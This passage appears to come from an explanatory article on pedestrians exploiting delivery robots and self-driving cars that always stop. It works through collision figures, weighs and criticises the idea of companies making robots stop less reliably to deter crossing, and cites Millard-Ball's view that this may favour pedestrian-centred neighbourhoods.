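If many people did this to the delivery robot, its estimate of how many people cross would go out of date. Suppose the share who cross rises from 10 to 60 per cent. A robot that still used the old figure would keep creeping, and its collisions would rise from one to six per 1,000 meetings. Once it updated the figure, it would wait for everybody. People who have learned to trust robots may also step in front of one that hasn't detected them or can't stop in time.

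A company could discourage this by making its robots stop a little less reliably. With the values in the table, people would stop crossing if more than 2.5 per cent of robots kept going. If a person counted a collision as 100,000 seconds instead of 1,000, a chance of 1 in 4,000 would be enough. Careless human drivers already have this effect unintentionally. A company that did it deliberately would be putting people at risk of injury to save its robots a few seconds. The risk would be greatest for people who cross without knowing about the threat, such as small children.

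It is also debatable whether crossing in front of a robot that will stop counts as exploitation. According to UC Santa Cruz's account of his article, Millard-Ball expects the strategic disadvantage to slow self-driving cars in cities and perhaps hamper their adoption, but he also thinks it may help create neighbourhoods designed around people on foot. A pedestrian who now uses a right of way they once gave up out of fear has gained something, even though a planner that counts only the robot's time records a loss.
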